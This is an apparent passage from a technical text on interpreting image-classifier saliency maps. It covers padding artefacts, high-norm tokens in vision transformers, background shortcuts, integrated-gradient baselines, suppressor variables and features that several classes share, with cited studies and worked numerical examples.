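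Zero padding can produce bright cells even in a completely blank image. Suppose the first layer produces an activation of 2 everywhere because its filter includes a constant term. A second filter subtracts each cell's left neighbour from its right neighbour. In the interior the result is 2 − 2 = 0, but at the left border the left neighbour is padding, so the result is 2 − 0 = 2. At the right border the result is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the only bright cells lie along the left edge.

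Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, ran this test on a traffic-light detector that had found a small light in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down the image. They gave the detector an input of zeros and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first layer's average was uniform. In the second, the outermost cells had different values, and this rim grew thicker in later layers. By the eighth layer, lines had begun to spread inwards from the borders.

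In a band near the top of the image, these lines raised the detector's score for "background" and lowered its score for "traffic light". One clearly visible light inside the band got a detection score of 7%. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the scene up or down so that the light left the band, the detector found it with a high score.

They also retrained the detector with mirror padding, which fills the frame with reflected values from the feature map instead of zeros. The detector's average precision rose from 49.6% to 57% when a detection had to overlap the true box by at least half.

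Padding artefacts can differ from one border to another. Many networks take images 224 pixels wide, and at this size a ResNet's downsampling layers effectively use the padding only at the top and left. Enlarging the images to 225 pixels evens out the padding. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy rose slightly after retraining at that size, from 75.65% to 76.01%.

Alsallakh and colleagues measured activations and detections, not saliency maps. But Grad-CAM computes a weighted sum of feature maps, so a line along the border of a feature map with a high positive weight will appear in the saliency map too.

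### Position information away from the border

Padding can also influence cells well inside the image. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) kept the weights of trained networks fixed and trained a small decoder to predict the horizontal position of each location from the feature maps. With ResNet-152, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.93 on photographs and 0.99 on completely black or white images. A decoder given the blank images directly, without the network, had a correlation of zero.

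In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 in the first group of layers to 0.66 in the fifth. A deep cell over a blank wall can therefore carry information about its own position. Islam and colleagues identify zero padding as a main source of this information. A decoder's success shows that the information is present, but the classifier might not use it.

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, come closer to measuring its use. They looked for filters whose activations along a border differed sharply from those elsewhere. Ordinary edge filters also respond to padding, so they compared the border activations with the most extreme activations in the interior. This left 2.0% of the filters examined in ResNet-50 (81 filters), 2.7% in MobileNetV3 and 1.7% in GoogLeNet. The count depends heavily on the threshold, and a slightly looser one gave 193 filters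 in ResNet-50.

One filter outside this count was most active along the second row from the top. Its window was too small to reach the padding from there, so an earlier layer must have passed on information about the padding. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced zero padding with reflected values, the filter's response to the border disappeared.

They then made this replacement for only the 81 filters in ResNet-50. The total probability that the network gave to "drum" across the test images fell by 9%, and the total for "cheetah" rose by 10%. Changing 81 other filters chosen at random had little effect on most classes. Information about the border therefore affects the class scores, but it rarely decides the label. Even among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 got a different label.

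If a saliency map has a bright strip along one edge, a useful control is to compute the map for a blank image of the same size, using the same class, layer and colour scale. A similar strip on the blank image suggests that the strip comes from padding rather than from anything in the photograph.

### Tokens with unusually large values

The premise is even less reliable for vision transformers. A vision transformer turns each patch of the photograph into a token, a list of several hundred numbers, and uses one additional token called the class token. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately.

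A patch's token keeps its place in the sequence, so software can always draw the token's saliency over the original patch. But after a single attention step, the token can contain information from anywhere in the image.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported bright specks on plain backgrounds in the attention maps of several transformers. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on unlabelled images, they found that most output tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens usually belonged to patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours, such as patches of uniform background.

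To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on one token at a time. The models could recover less information about a patch from its token when that token was high-norm. They identified the token's position correctly 22.8% of the time for high-norm tokens, against 41.7% for ordinary ones, and reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens.

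The result reversed when the task was to label the whole image. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a single high-norm token identified the aircraft type 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. A token displayed over empty sky may therefore carry a good deal of information about the aircraft and very little about the sky. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet, where the accuracies were 69.0% and 65.8%.

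Darcet and colleagues concluded that large transformers learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. They tested this by training new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and the models stored the information in the registers instead. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

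High-norm tokens were more common near the edge of the image. Darcet and colleagues think this is because people tend to put the subject in the centre, so the edges contain more uninformative background, although the pattern looks like a padding effect.

### Attention maps and attributions

The bright specks first appeared in attention maps, which are not attributions. An attention map usually shows how heavily the class token weights each patch in the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, or heads. In a single head, the class token receives

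$$\sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the attention weight for token $i$ and $v_i$ is the value that the layer computes from that token. The attention map shows only $p_i$.

Suppose the floor has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and the dog has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5. (Real values are lists of numbers, but this example uses single numbers.) The floor is four times as bright as the dog in the attention map, but it contributes 0.08 to the sum, while the dog contributes 1. The attention map is also the same whichever class the user asks about, because its formula contains no logit.

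In OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Darcet and colleagues found the specks in the quantities that determine the attention weights but not in the values. They think the step that computes the values filters out the specks. In such a model, a bright speck in the attention map is weak evidence of how much that token contributes in that layer.

Grad-CAM on a transformer multiplies activations by gradients, so a token with very large activations can also produce a bright spot at its position, unless the gradients cancel it out. The spot can make the rest of the map look dark. Setting the colour scale by the 99th percentile, as Tětková and colleagues did for barley grains, might not help, because more than 1% of the tokens can have high norms.

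### Moving the bright spot

If a high-norm token mainly stores information, its position in the image shouldn't matter much. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) by moving such tokens to other positions in trained models. In OpenCLIP, they traced the high norms to the sixth layer, where fewer than ten neurons (single values inside the small network that processes each token) were consistently very active at the affected patches.

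They then searched the layers up to that point for the neurons with the highest average activation at these patches. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

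This also let them add a register without retraining, by attaching one extra token to the input and moving the high activations from the image to that token. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%, and a method that uses its features to find objects located them correctly in 53.8% of images, up from 32.2%. With OpenCLIP's features, the same method barely improved, from 30.8% to 30.9%.

Switching the neurons off was much more harmful, lowering OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. The model evidently depends on the stored information but can keep it somewhere other than the floor.

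Moving a high-norm token onto a patch seems to erase the patch's own content. CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based, often mislabels an object if someone writes the name of a different object on it. In one experiment, such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they masked the writing's pixels (7.6%). The pixels under the brightest spot may therefore matter less than those elsewhere.

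Moving the tokens off the image also made the attention maps look cleaner. In OpenCLIP, the overlap between the bright area and the object people marked rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. But cleaner maps don't guarantee better overlap. DINOv2 scored 38.3% without registers and 33.9% when trained with them.

Jiang and colleagues worked mostly with two models and looked only at neurons. They acknowledge that attention layers or position information could also help create high-norm tokens.

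### The 2026 reassessment

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) tests five claims from the original register paper on more models.

The claim that bright artefacts are high-norm tokens held for the largest DINOv2 but not in general. In DINOv2-L, the next size examined, a patch could dominate the attention map without standing out in a map of token norms. This is somewhat surprising, since both earlier papers reported high-norm tokens in DINOv2 models of that size. A bright speck in an attention map therefore isn't enough to identify a high-norm token.

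Model size is a poor predictor of high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in smaller versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3, a transformer trained on labelled images, although the original claim, as they phrase it, is that these tokens appear in models with more than 300 million parameters. The norms were also higher in OpenCLIP-B than in the larger OpenCLIP-H. Darcet and colleagues had already noted such tokens in base-size models of both families, so this is more a correction of the simple size rule than a new discovery.

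The link with uninformative patches held for DeiT3-M, OpenCLIP-B and the largest DINOv2 model. It was much weaker in Swin-S, which limits attention to small windows, and absent in PVT-b2. Both are hierarchical transformers, whose patch grids get coarser from stage to stage.

Baxevanakis and colleagues then repeated the tests of what high-norm tokens contain. The table shows how often a single token was enough to label an ImageNet photograph correctly, and how large the error was in reconstructing the token's own patch.

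| Model | Correct label, ordinary token | Correct label, high-norm token | Pixel error, ordinary token | Pixel error, high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0% | 68.3% | 337 | 926 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2% | 69.5% | 573 | 984 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2% | 79.0% | 801 | 1,506 |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6% | 57.0% | 383 | 522 |
| Swin-S | 74.1% | 76.2% | 3,945 | 3,687 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% | 3,826 | 5,132 |

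The first three models fit the original account well. DINOv2-S has no clear outliers, but it still has a "high-norm" column because that column covers the top 2% of tokens in every model. In Swin-S, the high-norm tokens were better than ordinary ones at reconstructing their own pixels, and in PVT-b2 they were worse at identifying the image. A bright background patch in Swin-S or PVT-b2 therefore doesn't necessarily store a summary of the photograph.

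The evidence about position is less consistent. In the largest DINOv2, the linear model located 45.5% of ordinary tokens correctly but only 7.6% of high-norm ones. In OpenCLIP-B, it located 8.2% of high-norm tokens correctly and 6.8% of ordinary ones, although its average error was larger for the high-norm tokens. In PVT-b2, it located every high-norm token correctly, which could happen if they always appeared in the same place.

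The fifth claim, that registers remove the artefacts without reducing accuracy, held for DINOv2, the only family for which Baxevanakis and colleagues had trained versions with registers. The attention maps became clean, and accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points at every model size. To check whether a bright background patch in a DINOv2 map came from a storage token, a reader can run the version with registers on the same photograph. If the patch goes dark and the label stays the same, it probably did. The comparison can't prove this, because the two versions are separately trained models.

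## Background and empty space as real evidence

If replacing the bright patch with a different piece of floor lowers the "dog" logit, the floor's own pixels affected the score. Averaged gradients and displaced information can't explain the drop, because they brighten patches whose pixels don't affect the score. The map correctly highlights the floor because the classifier is using it.

### How a classifier learns the background

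When a classifier uses the floor as evidence for a dog, it is usually because the floor often appeared with that label in the training photographs. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable, whether the evidence comes from the dog or its surroundings.

Take a training set of 100 dogs and 100 cats. A pale floor appears in 90 of the dog photographs and 10 of the cat photographs. A snout detector fires on 80 of the dogs and none of the cats. The classifier gives each of these two features a weight, and both weights start at zero, so every photograph initially gets a "dog" probability of 0.5. With the standard loss, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to

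$$\sum_n (y_n-p_n)\,a_n,$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, $p_n$ is the predicted probability, and $a_n$ is 1 if photograph $n$ contains the feature and 0 otherwise. For the snout, the sum is 80 × 0.5 = 40. For the floor, it is 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40. After one step, the classifier relies on the floor exactly as much as on the snout.

Later training steps give more weight to the snout, which never appears on a cat. But the snout detector misses 20 dogs, and if most of those also stand on a pale floor, the floor keeps a positive weight. Researchers call a cue like the floor a shortcut or a spurious feature.

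### Replacing the background

Researchers test for a background cue by keeping the animal and changing what surrounds it. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) counts a cue as evidence for a class if removing it lowers that class's logit, even if the predicted label stays the same.

The reverse test removes the animal and measures how well a model performs on the background alone. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) applies this test to software that identifies individual jaguars. Blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that still reveals its pose and the framing, so the paper fills the hole with plausible scenery from an image generator. It then divides the software's accuracy on these pictures by its accuracy on the animal alone. A lower ratio means less reliance on the background.

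Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, measured how background affects 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li cut eight kinds of object out of photographs, pasted them onto eight kinds of background, and compared the classifiers' accuracy with their accuracy on the same objects against plain grey. The table gives some of the average changes for 20 of the classifiers, in percentage points.

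| | Sky | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

The classifiers did slightly worse on airplanes against sky than on airplanes against grey, whereas they should have done better if sky counted in favour of "airplane". Buildings may lower accuracy by raising the logits of rival labels such as "bus", or by making the outline harder to pick out. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues more generally that accuracy can fall even when a model doesn't rely on the background, and can be high even when it doesn't use the object.

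Li scored each kind of object by adding up the probabilities of all its ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog. In the result for dogs, a classifier would therefore have counted as correct even if the floor had made it confuse one breed with another.

Cutting and pasting can itself confuse a classifier, so Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. Fourteen classifiers passed this check on new photographs. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% when Li matched objects and backgrounds at random, and 43.7% on the hardest matching, which Li had chosen using other classifiers and other photographs. All 14 lost accuracy, but those with lower ImageNet accuracy lost more, so better models seem to depend less on the background.

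Backgrounds also affect vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tests 194 of them on several kinds of misleading cue, including backgrounds. Models trained on curated data beat those trained on unfiltered sets of the same size by up to 25% in worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of images a model handles worst. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked models to count details in altered pictures, such as the stripes on an Adidas logo with an extra stripe. Removing the background nearly doubled the models' accuracy, a gain of 21 percentage points. Vo and colleagues think the background had prompted the models to give a memorised answer.

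Wang and Lu replaced the activations at a background cue's location with those from the image without the cue, one layer at a time. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, where the cue's information had already spread to other parts of the grid. A map computed at the last layer can therefore be dark over a background that changed the score.

### People sorting features into object and background

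Pasting experiments test only the backgrounds that someone thought to try. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started from the features a network had learned and asked people to identify them.

Singla and Feizi used a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. For each class, they took the five features (channels) that contributed most to the logit on average. Five crowd workers then looked at the images that activated a feature most strongly, with the active area in red, and at versions altered to strengthen the feature. The workers decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labelled the feature "spurious". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla,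 Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| | First version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Features that workers judged | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious features | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with all five spurious | 3 | 15 |

These counts overstate the role of backgrounds, because "spurious" also covers separate objects, such as the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. The workers also didn't always agree. The Salient ImageNet website gives their answers for one feature of the walker hound, a breed of dog. Three workers chose the main object, and two of those mentioned its legs. A fourth chose the background, and a fifth chose a separate object.

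Whether a feature is labeled spurious also depends on the class. One feature, probably a mountain, was labeled spurious for ibex, ski and marmot but part of the object for volcano and valley. A spurious feature can still be good evidence. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning match, whose flame can hide the stick but still show that a match is there.

Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted pixels to test whether an ordinary classifier relied on these features. Their clearest case was the drake, a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the drake images correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on the bird itself lowered it by at most 4.6%. For 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on one such feature lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some part of the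 object did.

The noise followed enlarged activation maps, which may not match the boundary between duck and water. Singla and colleagues show a case where a background mask covered much of the object. In their later test of 42 models, they therefore enlarged the object's mask and treated everything outside it as background. They scored each model by how much more noise on the object hurt its performance than noise elsewhere did, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the largest possible difference. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, which suggests that transformers relied more on the surroundings. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison may not hold for newer ones.

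### Seals on ice

For a conservation project, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, trained a detector to draw boxes around harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They tested whether it recognised the seals or the ice around them.

A seal-detection project computed saliency maps for 76 test images with 132 labelled seals. The brightest pixel fell inside the seal's box for 94.7% of the boxes with LayerCAM, 92.4% with LIME and 69.7% with HiResCAM. LIME hides segments of the image at random and fits a simple linear model to the detector's responses. The project's version also gave extra weight to segments near a detection and suppressed distant background, so its high rate is weak evidence about whether the detector used the ice.

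They then altered the seals a few segments at a time and recorded the resulting changes in the detector's confidence, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Change to the seal | Average fall in confidence | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Filled with a constant colour | 0.97 | 97.3% |
| Replaced with noise | 0.87 | 80.0% |
| Blurred | 0.27 | 21.3% |

A separate run with black fill lists a success rate of 100%, but this covers only the 40 images in which the edit succeeded.

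The detector clearly needs the seal. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also conclude that it doesn't use the context as a shortcut, but their edits can't support that, because they changed only the seal and a thin ring around its box. A detector that fires only when it finds both a seal and ice would also stop firing when the seal was covered, so it could produce results like those in the first row of the table. Telling the two detectors apart would require replacing the ice while leaving the seal unchanged.

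In one mistake, the detector reported a seal where there was only a dark shape in open water, so it apparently didn't need ice around the shape in that case. Other false alarms came from patches of black ice. The maps for these were bright on the ice itself, which correctly showed what had set off the detector even though the bright region wasn't on an animal.

### Averaging maps over a whole dataset

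A single map can't show whether a classifier uses the floor regularly, and nobody can look through thousands of them. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, summarise many maps in what they call Segment Attribution Tables. Segmentation software first divides each photograph into named parts, such as "person", "rock" and "water". If $A$ is the saliency map and $M_i$ marks the pixels of part $i$ with ones, the part's score is its average saliency:

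$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y}(M_i\odot A)_{x,y},$$

where $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the part. For maps with negative values, Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of this average. They rank the parts within each photograph and then average the ranks over the dataset.

Hinns and Martens tested the method on photographs of six actions, each tied to one setting in the training images, such as climbing on rock or diving under water. One network was trained on these images alone, and another was also trained on photographs with other settings. They examined three of the actions for both networks, giving six tables. The person ranked first in only one of them, the second network's table for climbing. Rock ranked first in the first network's table for climbing.

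In another experiment, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding a text watermark to a corner of some zebra images, so they knew which shortcut to look for. With no watermarks in training, the watermark had an average rank of 9.5 out of 12 parts. It rose to 5.0 when 15% of the zebra images had one, and to 2.3 at 25%. Even at 25%, adding watermarks to the test images changed the network's accuracy by only 3.6%. When every zebra image in training had a watermark, the change was 50%, because the network had learned nothing else. The shortcut was therefore visible in the tables well before it had much effect on accuracy.

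Averaging saliency over a part's area can understate a large background's contribution. If the floor covers 1,000 pixels and has a total saliency of 20, its average is 0.02. An eye of 20 pixels with a total of 2 averages 0.1 and ranks above the floor, even though the floor contributes ten times as much. Hinns and Martens also record the totals, which are worth checking for backgrounds. The software must also name the floor, since the table leaves out unnamed parts. If the maps have the faults described earlier, averaging thousands of them won't remove an error they all share.

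### The gap in the letter C

In all these cases, the background contains something, such as water or rock. A classifier can also use empty space as evidence. For example, a C differs from an O only by the gap on its right.

Draw both letters in white on black, and divide the ring into four segments: top, left, bottom and right. Write $t$, $l$, $b$ and $r$ for the amount of white in each, from 0 to 1. A classifier computes

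$$y_C=t+l+b-2r,\qquad y_O=t+l+b+2r-1.$$

For a C, the first three values are 1 and $r$ is 0, so the logits are 3 for "C" and 2 for "O". For an O, they are 1 and 4. The difference between the logits is

$$y_C-y_O=1-4r.$$

The three strokes have cancelled out, so the model's output depends only on the gap. A saliency map that is brightest in the gap is therefore correct, although it would look like a mistake to anyone who expects important regions to contain something.

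Replacing one patch of background with another doesn't show whether the gap matters here, because swapping the gap's black for black from elsewhere changes nothing. Filling the gap with white lowers the "C" logit from 3 to 1.

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls such evidence a pertinent negative, something that must be absent for the classifier to keep its label. The method searches for the smallest addition to the blank parts of an image that changes the label. For the C, this is a faint stroke on the right with $r$ just above 0.25. The search also penalises additions that make the image look unnatural, using a network trained to reproduce ordinary images.

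The method was tested on data that included handwritten digits, in which a black pixel clearly means there is no ink. It is much less clear what counts as empty in a photograph, because even a bare floor has colour and texture.

### Why a black baseline hides black pixels

Some saliency methods can't highlight the gap at all. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the image $x$ with a reference image $x'$, called the baseline. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the result by the difference at each pixel:

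$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the logit and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, which avoids the saturation problem that affects ordinary gradients.

People often use a black image as the baseline for integrated gradients, so $x'_i=0$. A black pixel also has $x_i=0$, so the factor $x_i-x'_i$ in front of the integral is zero. The pixel therefore gets a score of zero, even if the classifier depends entirely on that pixel being black.

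The C shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The gradients of its logit are 1, 1, 1 and −2 for every input, so each score is the gradient times the difference from the baseline.

| Baseline | Top | Left | Bottom | Gap on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The map shows only the three strokes with a black baseline and only the gap with a white one, because the white baseline has all four segments filled and is therefore an O. Each row correctly shows how the image differs from its baseline.

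A white baseline likewise hides white pixels, and a grey one hides grey pixels. Some software subtracts the average colour of the training images before classifying an image. An array of zeros then stands for that average colour, so someone who believes the baseline is black will expect the map to miss black pixels when it actually misses pixels of the average colour. For the dog on the pale floor, a baseline close to the floor's colour could hide the floor even if the classifier uses it.

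### A background that cancels noise

A background unrelated to the class can also help a classifier. Suppose dogs in a collection are slightly paler than cats, but the lighting varies between photographs. The animal's brightness depends on both its own colour and the lighting, while the floor's brightness depends only on the lighting.

| Photograph | Animal | Floor | Animal minus floor |
|---|---|---|---|
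| Dog, dim light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog, bright light | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat, dim light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, bright light | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The floor's brightness alone can't distinguish the classes, since it is 0 or 2 equally often for dogs and cats. The animal's brightness alone isn't enough either, because a cat in bright light is paler than a dog in dim light. Subtracting the floor's brightness from the animal's cancels the effect of the lighting, so every photograph is classified correctly. Statisticians call a variable like the floor's brightness a suppressor.

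A saliency map can make the floor look like the main evidence. If the baseline for integrated gradients is the average photograph, with values of 1.5 for the animal and 1 for the floor, then for the dog in dim light the animal scores 1 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.5 and the floor scores −1 × (0 − 1) = 1. The floor is the brightest region, so a reader might wrongly conclude that dark floors go with dogs in this collection.

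Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) warned about this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where the inputs were brain signals. They proposed replacing each weight with a measure of how the input varies together with the model's output $\hat y$:

$$a_i=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

In the example, this gives 1 for the animal and 0 for the floor, although their weights are 1 and −1.

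*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a range of explanation methods on a similar two-variable problem. Only the first variable carries the class signal, but both contain random noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier gives the second variable $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the first. The uninformative variable therefore gets a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated, and many popular methods mark it as important.

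Wilming and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they want "important" to imply a statistical link with the class. That is reasonable if the map is supposed to teach someone what distinguishes dogs from cats. But the classifier relies on the floor and would make mistakes without it, so a map meant to show what the classifier relies on would be wrong if it left the floor dark.

Replacing the floor can't show whether it is a suppressor or a learned cue, because the logit may change in both cases. Training a second classifier on the floor alone can help distinguish them. If it predicts "dog" better than chance on new photographs, the floor carries information about the class. Otherwise, a suppressor is a plausible explanation, though the second classifier may have failed to learn a weak cue.

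## Paws and other features that several classes share

The second map of the dog on the pale floor was brightest on the front paws. Suppose it passes the checks described so far, so that HiResCAM gives the same bright region and covering the paws lowers the "dog" logit. The map still looks odd because cats have paws too, so it's hard to see how paws could have led the classifier to label this animal a dog.

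### Supporting a class and separating it from a rival

A feature supports a class if it raises that class's logit. It separates the class from a rival if it raises the class's logit more than the rival's. Paws can strongly support "dog" while barely separating it from "cat".

Take a classifier that uses only two features and adds up their contributions.

| | Dog logit | Cat logit | Margin (dog minus cat) |
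|---|---|---|---|
| Paws | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Ears | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The paws supply two thirds of the dog logit, so an accurate map for that logit is brightest on the paws. But they supply only 0.1 of the 2.1 margin. With two classes, the softmax function turns a margin $m$ into the probability

$$p_{\text{dog}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

which is 0.89 for a margin of 2.1. Covering the paws leaves a margin of 2.0 and a probability of 0.88. Covering the ears leaves a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52, which is little better than a coin toss. For choosing between these two labels, the classifier hardly needs the region that its map shows as brightest.

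*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) traces this kind of mismatch to the softmax function. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but it can change a map computed from a single logit. For example, subtracting the cat logit from both logits gives a second classifier. Its cat logit is always 0, and its dog logit gets 0.1 from the paws and 2.0 from the ears. The two classifiers' probabilities match on every photograph, but the second one's map for "dog" is brightest on the ears.

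Gradients have the same limitation. An activation with a positive gradient for one class may also have a positive gradient for another, as Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) point out in *CASE*. *Finer-CAM* (2025) gives this as a reason CAM maps often miss the details that distinguish similar species.

### Paws are generic only relative to a rival

We can add a third class, "car". Paws lower its logit by 1, and ears don't affect it. The margin of "dog" over "car" is 4.5 − (−1) = 5.5. Paws contribute 4.0 of this and ears 1.5, so paws are the main feature separating "dog" from "car", although they hardly separate "dog" from "cat".

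The table gives the probabilities when the classifier chooses among all three.

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| Paws covered | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Ears covered | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Covering the paws now noticeably lowers the probability of "dog", and all of the lost probability goes to "car". The choice between dog and cat is almost unaffected.

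Most of ImageNet's classes aren't animals, but many are breeds of dog. Paws in a photograph of a beagle may rule out hundreds of labels but do little to distinguish it from other breeds, which are probably the labels it is most easily confused with. Calling paws a generic feature therefore makes sense only if it is clear which classes are being compared.

### Pixel changes and animal parts in real networks

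The difference between support and separation also appears in trained networks. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated an experiment on nine networks that changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes along the gradient of the target class's logit raised that logit, while changes along the gradient of its margin over the strongest rival raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy.

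Eriksson and colleagues consider this result unsurprising, since a method that targets the probability should be better at changing it. But it does confirm that a higher logit is a poor proxy for a more secure label.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) compared feet with eyes directly in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They searched for the smallest region of a photograph that, when blurred, makes the probability of its class drop sharply. The search produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, with lower values for more salient pixels.

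Fong and Vedaldi noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet. To test this, they took 3,558 ImageNet photographs from 76 animal classes in which people had marked visible eyes and feet, and averaged the mask over a window of 5 by 5 pixels around each mark. On average, eyes were more salient than feet in all 76 classes, but the gap varied a lot. The mask value, which is lower where the image is more salient, was 3.82 times as high at the feet as at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times as high for bison.

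The search lowers the probability rather than the logit, so this result doesn't show that feet contribute less to the logit. In the two-class example, blurring the paws hardly affects the probability, so the same search would pick the ears even though the paws add twice as much to the dog logit. The result fits the idea that faces separate species better than feet do, but feet may still add a lot to their class's logit.

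Some of the gap may also come from the method. The search starts from a circle in the centre of the photograph, which could favour faces if they tend to be nearer the centre than feet. The mask is a grid of 28 by 28 cells enlarged by a factor of eight, so the value at an eye partly reflects the face around it.

### "The map is on the paws, so it doesn't explain why this is a dog"

This objection sounds obvious, but it takes several steps:

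1. The map for "dog" is brightest on the paws.
2. The paws therefore contributed more to the dog logit than other parts of the image did.
3. The paws raised the logits of the rival classes by about as much.
4. A feature that raises two logits equally gives no reason to prefer one class to the other.
5. To explain why the classifier chose "dog" is to give its reasons for preferring "dog" to the rivals.
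6. The map therefore doesn't explain why the classifier chose "dog".

Anyone can check step 1 by looking at the map. Step 2 depends on the map being accurate, so the errors described earlier can make that step false.

Step 3 is usually a guess, because the fact that cats have paws doesn't show how paws affect the classifier's cat logit. The classifier may have learned a detail such as visible claws, which most cats can retract and dogs can't. If the paws add 3.0 to the dog logit, as before, but only 0.5 to the cat logit, the map for "dog" is exactly the same, but the paws now contribute 2.5 to the margin, more than the 2.0 from the ears. Covering the paws and recording the change in both logits would show which kind of classifier this is.

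Step 4 is simple arithmetic for any one rival. It doesn't apply to "car", because the paws lower that logit.

The disagreement is about step 5. A defender of the map can reply that it correctly shows which parts of the image raised the dog logit. Grad-CAM's formula contains no other class's logit, and the paws did raise the dog logit most. On this view, the map isn't wrong just because the reader wanted to know something else.

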